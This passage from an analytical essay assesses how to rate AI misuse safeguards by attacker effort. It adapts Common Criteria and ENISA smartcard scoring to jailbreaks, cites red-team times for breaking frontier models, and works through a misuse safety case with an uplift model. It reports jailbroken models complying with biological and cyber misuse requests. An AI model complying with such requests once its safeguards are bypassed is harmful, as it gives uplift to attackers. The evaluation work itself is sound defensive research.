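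ISO and IEC first addressed the problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC 22440, was still partly in draft in April 2026. It will describe how critical systems may use "encapsulated" networks, presumably networks inside a conventional system that limits the effects of their mistakes.

Encapsulation may be hard to apply to a misuse safeguard. If a neural network controls a heater, a simple thermostat can cut the power when the temperature gets too high. No equally simple device can check whether a reply contains harmful help, so developers usually check one model with another. A safeguard that needs a neural network to recognize harm therefore cannot rely on Part 3's methods, and the safety argument has to depend more on testing.

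### Which numbers survive

Three kinds of number are defensible, each under its own conditions.

| Number | Conditions | What makes it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of one fixed prompt | Same version, new conversation for each try, reliable judge | A change to the prompt or the system |
| PFD for people who simply ask | Same version, representative and independent sample of requests, reliable judge | A system update, or a jailbreak that spreads among those people |
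| Effort needed to find a jailbreak | Same version, stated group of attackers with stated skills and tools | A system update, better tools, or a published jailbreak |

No single probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers every attacker. Only the PFD for people who make a harmful request without a jailbreak is close to what the IEC means by the term. For someone who already has a working jailbreak, the relevant figure is how often that jailbreak succeeds.

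## Rating how hard a jailbreak is to find

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security certification, independent laboratories attack products such as smartcards and operating systems. They grade each product by how much effort a successful attack takes, rather than by a failure rate. The score for that effort, called the *attack potential*, might suit misuse safeguards better than a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

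### Five factors and a points table

The method comes from an annex to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow. ISO and IEC publish the same content under the name ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to the Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

An evaluator rates each attack on five factors. *Elapsed time* is the time from first suspecting a weakness to finishing the attack. *Expertise* is general skill. A layman has none, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. *Knowledge of the target* means information about the particular product, from public documents to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. *Window of opportunity* is how much access the attacker needs and how likely they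 are to be caught while using it. *Equipment* ranges from downloadable tools to custom-made ones.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
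| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

The factors overlap, since skill or better equipment can save time. Motivation gets no points, although the board lists it as part of attack potential.

The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works. The total determines which of the Common Criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can pass. At the lowest level, the evaluator mostly searches public sources for known weaknesses, while at the top two, the evaluator works methodically through the developer's design documents.

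| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential required | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product, however many others it withstood. For example, if a developer aims for AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluator finds an attack worth 21 points, the product fails. A PFD, by contrast, is an average over all demands.

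The board warns that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other types of technology. Its worked example does not quite follow the table. In the example, users protect their accounts with a code of at least four digits, and a lockout limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit codes, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The board gives this attack 1 point in total and says that it falls below Basic. By the table, the attack should get 2 points, 1 for the 42 hours and 1 for easy access, and it cannot fall below Basic because Basic starts at 0.

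The example shows how to turn a probability into effort. Suppose each try at a harmful request succeeds independently with probability 0.001, and an assistant allows 60 tries an hour. An attacker would need about 17 hours on average to succeed, which earns no points for time.

### Ten minutes, seven hours and three months

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, after which the model complied with 98 per cent of biological misuse requests. Breaking the later system took an expert over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak, which worked on 89 per cent of the requests.

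The institute did not score these attacks by the Common Criteria, so the points below are an interpretation. The third attack is hypothetical, because there seems to be no public record of a jailbreak that took one person months. In it, an expert works for three months, builds special software and needs access to the assistant throughout.

| Factor | Ten-minute attack | Seven-hour attack | Three-month attack |
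|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 (proficient) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialized) |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **30** |
| Attack potential required | Basic | Basic | Beyond High |

Both real attacks fall in the Basic band, and either would make the product fail at every AVA_VAN level. The 40-fold difference in time doesn't affect the score, because the scale treats all times under a day the same. The ten-minute attack scores lower only because following a published method presumably takes less skill than inventing one. The institute's tester was an expert in both cases, so scoring by the tester's actual skill would give both attacks a 7.

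The seven-hour attack is close to the next band. It would score 10 if the attacker also needed information that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, or 11 if the attacker instead needed specialized software. A two-day attack could also score 11, with 1 point for time and 4 for the longer access. A longer attack can therefore add points for both time and access when the attacker needs access to the product throughout.

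The score for the three-month attack is much less certain. The window of opportunity is rated "difficult" when an attacker needs at least a month of access. That makes sense for a machine in a guarded building, but anyone can subscribe to a chat assistant for three months. If the evaluator treated access as unlimited, the total would drop to 20, which is High instead of Beyond High, and the product would fail AVA_VAN.5. If the evaluator also rated the equipment as standard, the total would be 16, or Moderate. A developer whose account bans reliably kept attackers out could argue for more points.

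Elapsed time also does not reflect how many people are working. A jailbreak found within a week gets the same points whether one expert or fifty in the same field worked on it. The total hours reported from Anthropic's contest and bounty programmes therefore cannot be entered directly in the table.

### Effort by subject, developer and access

The institute's other comparisons show how uneven safeguards are. Each figure is the time an expert needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak, one that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

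| What differs | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | Non-biological misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Access | Open weights (anyone can download the model): 20 minutes | Closed weights: 5 hours |

None of these attacks took a day, so the Common Criteria scale would give all of them 0 points for time.

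The AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work the developer put into them. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, even within a well-defended subject.

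In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the red team, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". A single attack on each system is also weak evidence of the typical effort. If the chance of success per hour were constant on each system, times of 10 minutes on one and seven hours on the other would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the ratio of their average times. The recorded times are also for specialists. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, and cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

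The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Results from 2026 are similar. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a May New York Times article, the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is probably the test in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, in which a universal jailbreak also took six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

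Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes for non-biological misuse in the earlier report. Cybersecurity safeguards may be catching up with those for biology, although the two tests used different models and probably different requests.

The AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. In February 2026, the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

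When software does much of the searching, an expert's hours understate the effort, and money may be a better measure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI ran its test in July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks reported before launch. Even so, the institute's success with GPT-5.6 suggests that FAR.AI's result shows only that the model withstood the amount of effort FAR.AI put in.

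### The second user pays almost nothing

The two attacks behind the 40-fold difference are not directly comparable, because the ten-minute attack used a weakness that somebody else had already found and published, while the seven-hour attack required a new discovery. If the new jailbreak became public and the developer did not fix it, the next user might need only minutes. The standard method gives each attack a single score, which mostly reflects the effort of finding it.

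Smartcard evaluators have long dealt with this problem. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates *identification* (working out and demonstrating an attack) from *exploitation* (repeating it on another card). ENISA explains that people who rely on a certificate need to know how hard an attack is "once a script is published on the Internet". Evaluators assume that a different person carries out the exploitation, with full instructions from whoever found the attack. The European Commission had not yet adopted the 2025 version when ENISA published it.

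| Factor | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under 1 hour; under 1 day; under 1 week; under 1 month; over 1 month; over 4 months | 0; 1; 2; 3; 5; 6 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise: layman; proficient; expert; experts in several fields | 0; 2; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge: public; restricted; sensitive; critical; most critical | 0; 2; 4; 6; 9 | 0; 2; 3; 5; not feasible |
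| Cards needed: under 10; under 30; under 100; over 100 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Equipment: none; standard; specialized; bespoke; several bespoke types | 0; 1; 3; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |

Using special test cards can add up to 9 points, but only in the identification phase. The evaluator then adds the points from the two phases. A total of 15 or less earns no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

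If the next user of each of the three jailbreaks is a layman with a personal computer who can follow the instructions in under an hour, exploitation scores 2 points, all for equipment.

| | Ten-minute attack | Seven-hour attack | Three-month attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Exploitation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Attackers resisted | Not even Basic | Not even Basic | Not even Basic |

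The smartcard time scale starts at one hour, so the seven-hour attack now gets a point for time. The three-month attack's rating changes more. Under the general table, a safeguard that fell only to this attack resisted High attackers, or Moderate ones if access was unlimited. Under the smartcard table, the same safeguard is one point short of resisting even Basic attackers, because repeating the attack takes so little effort.

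This only partly fixes the problem, because a high score for identification can still outweigh a low one for exploitation. As an extreme example, a jailbreak that took more than four months, experts in several fields, several kinds of bespoke equipment and the developer's most closely guarded information to find would score 29 for identification. With 2 points for exploitation, the total would be 31, and the safeguard would count as resisting High attackers even though anyone with the instructions could repeat the attack in minutes.

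A developer could report the two scores separately instead. The identification score would apply while only the finder knows the jailbreak, and the exploitation score would apply to anyone who gets a copy. The exploitation score matters sooner if the finder shares the jailbreak. ENISA treats full sharing as the worst case, and notes that rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves. Hobbyists who want attention have an incentive to post their jailbreaks.

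ENISA has a stricter rule for secrets that all cards share. If the first attack reveals a master key, exploitation scores zero points, because the instructions can include the key. A universal jailbreak on a hosted assistant is much like a master key, since everyone uses the same model. Under that rule, the three-month attack would score only 13.

When an attack developed for one card works on later ones, the original development time counts only up to a date set by the certification bodies. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, the developer of a new AI model could not claim credit for the months someone spent finding a jailbreak that is now public.

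### Where the smartcard method fits badly

Even specialists in secure hardware have doubts about using the smartcard method more widely. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, lists several in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that certifies secure chips and devices. He says that evaluators apply the method to products it was never meant for because few other accepted methods exist. The method emphasizes physical attacks, and the number of cards an attacker destroys means little when the attack is remote. Smartcards are also hard to update, whereas manufacturers regularly patch connected devices.

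All of these objections apply to a hosted assistant. The last one partly favours the developer, who can change the safeguard for every user at once, so a published jailbreak may work for only a few days. The Common Criteria can partly account for this. The board's manual gives the example of a key that changes every week, which makes a two-week attack impossible. But a jailbreak that takes minutes to repeat would still be useful on the day it is published.

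O'Donoghue also says that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts. He describes a chain of four weaknesses that each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification when rated alone. ENISA's guide tells evaluators to rate the entire path, not each step. Similarly, a jailbreak tester would have to rate the combination of techniques that gets an attacker all the answers they need. The board's manual also warns of the opposite error. One weakness can make another easier to exploit, so a product may be weaker than its individual scores indicate.

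GlobalPlatform's group is drafting attack levels designed for software. A low-level attack uses public tools and limited time, a medium-level one requires significant expertise and tools that the attackers have made or adapted, and an advanced one takes high expertise and significant time. The institute's ten-minute attack would probably be low and its seven-hour attack medium, so the levels would separate them better than the points do. The group also lists AI agents as a new topic in judging how long an attack takes. An agent that searches for weaknesses unattended might replace weeks of skilled work with computing time. ENISA classes equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard, so even several thousand euros of computing would barely change the score.

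Very long attacks would be hard to rate by any of these methods. Smartcard evaluators rarely spend more than three months on an attack. They may extrapolate to longer ones only when analysis or measurements show how the required time scales, for example when part of a secret key has leaked and they can estimate how long recovering the rest would take. Testers searching for a jailbreak usually have no such measure of progress, so a tester who has failed for a month has little basis for predicting success in the sixth month.

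### Scoring schemes made for AI

No one appears to have published an attempt to rate an AI model or a jailbreak by its Common Criteria attack potential. The board allows the points to be adjusted, so such a rating could be developed. It would need a time scale that distinguishes minutes from hours, a rule for counting people and computing costs, and separate scores for finding and repeating an attack.

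Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with established systems such as CVSS, which rates the severity of ordinary software vulnerabilities. They examined how much the scores varied between attacks, since a system that gives every attack nearly the same score does little to help compare them. The Common Criteria time scale would do badly by that test on the institute's figures.

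A standard from the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA, 2024) sorts attacks on language models into four classes, from random attacks to "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals. This classification resembles the factor for knowledge of the target. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues) proposes certifying whole applications built on such models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives jailbreak techniques a numerical score for real-world effectiveness and risk, and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale similarly scores the severity of reported jailbreaks.

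## Building a safety case from attacker effort

A developer who knows that a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) noted that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., May 2025) offers one way to do this. The paper, written jointly by the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Redwood Research and others, describes how a hypothetical developer uses red-team results to estimate yearly harm.

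### If the model cannot do the harm

The simplest safety case is an *inability case*, in which a developer argues that a model couldn't add much to a risk even with every safeguard removed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make this argument for cyberattacks.

The developer first picks risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, the AI helps a technically skilled non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses practice tasks that require the same skills as the attack, and tests whether the AI helps the non-expert perform as well as the apprentice. The risk models should cover the easiest attacks that could still cause serious harm, because an AI that can't help with those probably can't help with harder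 ones. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

An inability case argues that the model cannot help with misuse, so it does not depend on how much effort an attacker needs to get past safeguards. It fails once tests show that the model can help. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who already knows that the unprotected assistant would be dangerous, and who has to show that safeguards bring the risk down to that of a less capable model. In functional safety terms, an inability case can be interpreted as arguing that the equipment under control is not hazardous enough to need a safety function, and a safeguard case as arguing that the safety function works well enough.

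Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk, because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than exists, whereas Clymer and colleagues set a numerical threshold for expected harm, which a developer could measure in deaths or financial damage per year.

### Paying people to break the safeguards

The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, account bans, identity checks that make new accounts hard to open, and daily updates against newly found jailbreaks. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when a novice might be able to afford them.

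Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. They hide the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. If any requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can replace them with milder ones, but then has to show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

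The red team consists of contractors and members of the public in a bounty programme. Contractors get a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they reveal. They own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may reword a request, split it up, or start with the request that looks easiest. They can use anything available to a novice, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale. The developer grades each answer by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer, as Sharma and colleagues did.

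Each tester's results form an *effort curve*, which shows how many requests the tester has fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The curve climbs slowly if the tester needs a new trick for every request. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays at zero until that point and then jumps to almost all of the requests.

If the developer banned testers during the main test, the testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers cannot try. As a hypothetical example, if a tester spent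 30 hours and would have been banned four times, and replacing an account takes five hours, the adjusted time is 30 + (4 × 5) = 50 hours.

The test also has to account for daily updates, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker can use only three answers a day, so in the test the update runs after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

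Finally, the developer combines the curves into a single distribution and extends it to more requests and longer times than anyone tested. The authors acknowledge that this extrapolation is hard to justify. They prefer that testing continue throughout deployment, so that the developer does not have to extrapolate far.

### From hours to expected harm

The *uplift model* turns the combined curve into added risk. Its inputs come from several places.

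| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time *t* that attackers put into an attempt | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
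| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with a safeguarded assistant | Calculated |

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

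R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integrals average the chance of success over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. Uplift is the difference between the two risks:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre, but this must be a mistake, because the paper defines p_pre for the unprotected assistant. With p_pre in the formula, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would appear to give a negative uplift.

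The remaining step is to find p_post from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone with an unprotected assistant needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same person gets the same answers and has the same chance of success, but also spends *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because the delay makes some attackers run out of time or patience.

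The formula resembles the one for the pressure vessel, where the rate of demands times the probability of failure on demand (PFD) gave the rate of accidents. But the chance of success here also accounts for attackers failing for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as clumsy laboratory work, so it is not a PFD.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and each success causes 100 units of harm. After 60 days, an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without AI and a 1 per cent chance with an unprotected assistant.

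An attacker can use three answers a day. With safeguards in place, the attacker must spend two extra days on evasion for every day of progress, and so gets 60 answers in 60 days. Without safeguards, that would have taken 20 days. If 20 days with an unprotected assistant give a 0.4 per cent chance of success, then 60 days with the safeguarded one give the same chance.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected harm a year | Uplift |
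|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 50 × 100 × 0.001 = 5 | – |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.4% | 50 × 100 × 0.004 = 20 | 15 |
| Safeguarded assistant, after someone shares a universal jailbreak for free | 1% | 50 × 100 × 0.01 = 50 | 45 |

With a threshold of 20 units of uplift, the developer could release the assistant, but would have to act once the jailbreak spread.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the AI Security Institute's seven-hour jailbreak would take the attacker in the same example less than one of the 60 days. If it kept working, uplift would stay close to 45. If an update disabled each jailbreak after three answers and the next one took another seven hours, every day of progress would require almost another day of jailbreaking, and the attacker would make 32 days of progress in 60. So against an attacker this skilled, nearly all the protection comes from the updates. Novices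 would presumably need far longer than seven hours, but a developer who uses expert testers as a cautious substitute for novices can't also count the novices' lack of skill as protection.

### A jailbreak that appears overnight

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing after release, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. The developer can make the correction by improving a safeguard or, in the extreme case, by restricting access.

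To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the worst case. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue at the rate they would manage without safeguards. In the invented example, an attacker has made ten days' worth of progress by day 30. The remaining 30 days count in full, so the attacker finishes with 40 days' worth instead of 20.

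The risk, averaged over many runs, climbs for some time and then levels off, because attempts take a while to succeed. With the paper's example settings, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough. The same reasoning applies to the response time of Marszal's reactor.

The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary. It stands for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The authors also recommend that developers rehearse their response before release.

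The developer's promised month starts when it notices the problem, which in the example leaves about two months for noticing it. If a group passed a jailbreak around privately for ten weeks before the developer noticed, the developer could keep its promise and still let the risk cross the threshold.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search for them. In the numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one less likely. A developer who cuts the response time from a month to a week may therefore reduce the harm from each jailbreak but face just as many of them.

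The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as useful to an attacker as an unprotected one.
- An attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using.
- The jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing.

A complicated jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise developers not to count on this loss in a safety case. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent at its highest thinking effort.

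### The claims and their evidence

The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims, in which the lower claims support the higher ones.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise a given class of risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices in one particular way | Expert assessment of capability tests |
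| C2 | While the safeguards and policies stay in place, that risk stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | The three policies |
| C2.2 | The tests give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead | Red-team results, ban tests, the uplift model and the simulation |
| C2.3 | That bound is below the threshold now | The current estimate |
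| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place and keep working | The policies, and the lack of outsiders who are both able and motivated to remove them |

C1 is only one line, but it excludes every other route to the same harm, including skilled groups with more money than the novice. C2.2 has the most parts. Among other things, it requires that the requests be representative, that the testers be at least as capable as real novices, and that the model behave no better in tests than in use.

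"Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for the claims that the requests are representative, that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious, and that the simulation's assumptions are cautious.

Safety cases have had a formal role in Britain's nuclear industry since 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares that tradition with the newer work on AI. One of its criticisms is that the template by Goemans and colleagues includes evidence for a claim about new kinds of cyberattack but gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Specialists in safety assurance could make the same criticism of the bare entries for expert assessment.

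Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases begin too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights only confirm the result. AI developers, they say, instead test a finished model and call it safe when they find no problem. They were writing about earlier papers, and their criticism applies only partly to the Clymer case, where testing continues while the assistant is in use. But the Clymer argument still starts with a finished, dangerous model, whereas a plant engineer would ask, before adding a shutdown system, whether the hazard could be designed out. An appendix mentions removing hazardous material from the training data, or removing the resulting knowledge from the model afterwards, but neither measure is part of the case.

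### How good the experts' guesses are

An experiment provides a check on expert estimates of how much AI helps novices. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent in the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

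In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the uplift before the results came out. The group consisted of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
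| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate forecasters. A developer who had used these forecasts for p_none and p_pre would have overestimated uplift, which is safer than underestimating it.

Experts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI models. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A developer cannot use a single safety margin to correct for both this error and the experts' overestimation of novices.

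Experts in that survey also estimated something close to the uplift model's final output. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. That would cut the uplift from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. But the experts judged the two measures together, so the effect of the safeguards alone can't be separated out, and an AI developer has no control over DNA suppliers.

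Another difficulty is that forecasters disagree. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. The uplift model multiplies everything else by the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if experts disagree 200-fold about either, the estimated uplift also varies 200-fold, however careful the red team was.

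Estimates for cyberattacks have similar problems. Of the 20 experts invited for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven answered every question, and some understood the question differently from the others. Because suitable people were scarce, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate uplift in only one of its attack scenarios and used language models to simulate experts in the rest.

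It also warns that a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected damage, which can't be seen from the average, *D*. In the invented example, *D* would be 100 whether every success caused 100 units of harm or one success in 100 caused 10,000 units and the others none. A government might tolerate the first case but not the second, so it would also need to know how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount.

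Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution about any safety case that depends heavily on its details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none. They suggest choosing cautious parameter values, but warn that a developer that always assumes the worst will keep raising false alarms.

Writing the guesses down at least lets others see which one affects the result most. In the example, experts who disagree about the number of attempts can calculate how much their disagreement changes the result, which they could not do with a statement that the safeguards are "robust". The calculation is much less useful for proving that a particular threshold has been met.

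### Paid testers and real attackers

The case depends on the testers being more capable, on average, than individual novices. But a deployed assistant is exposed to all its users at once, and one successful jailbreak is enough if the person who finds it shares it. A small team of excellent testers may miss a jailbreak that one of many thousands of hobbyists finds by luck. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their testers keep working after release and search social media and black markets for other people's jailbreaks.

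The testers' budget matters too. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The novice in the safety case may have almost $30,000, so a developer who relied on this result would have evidence for less than half of what that attacker could spend.

Real attackers may also be withholding their best jailbreaks. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that some people save them until more capable models make them worth using. If so, the developer's searches would find little, and its risk estimate would stay low until a new release gave these people a reason to act. This is a conjecture about motives, but it points to a gap in the safety case, because a developer that sees no jailbreaks in circulation cannot tell whether attackers have none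 or are waiting to use them.

### Attackers who change their plans

In the uplift model, attackers make a fixed number of requests each day, and they make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant. A real attacker might skip the requests that the safeguards block best and find that information elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues partly account for this by letting testers choose the order, which makes the testers' job easier than an attacker's. They also tell developers to set the daily number of requests at an upper limit for the whole project.

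The daily limit is more fragile than it looks. Frequent updates are so effective because a novice is assumed to gain nothing from more than three answers a day, which experts are supposed to confirm. But someone with a working jailbreak could ask all 60 questions on the first evening and read the answers over the following weeks, so an update the next morning would come too late. The limit is sounder for questions that arise only during the work, such as when an experiment goes wrong, because nobody can ask those in advance.

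The fixed pattern also underestimates risk when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took a year, an attacker would get almost no answers during a 60-day attempt, so p_post would be close to zero, lower than the 0.1 per cent chance without any AI. The assistant would then appear to prevent harm by wasting attackers' time, but a sensible attacker would give up on it and carry on without it. A developer can avoid this error by never setting p_post below p_none.

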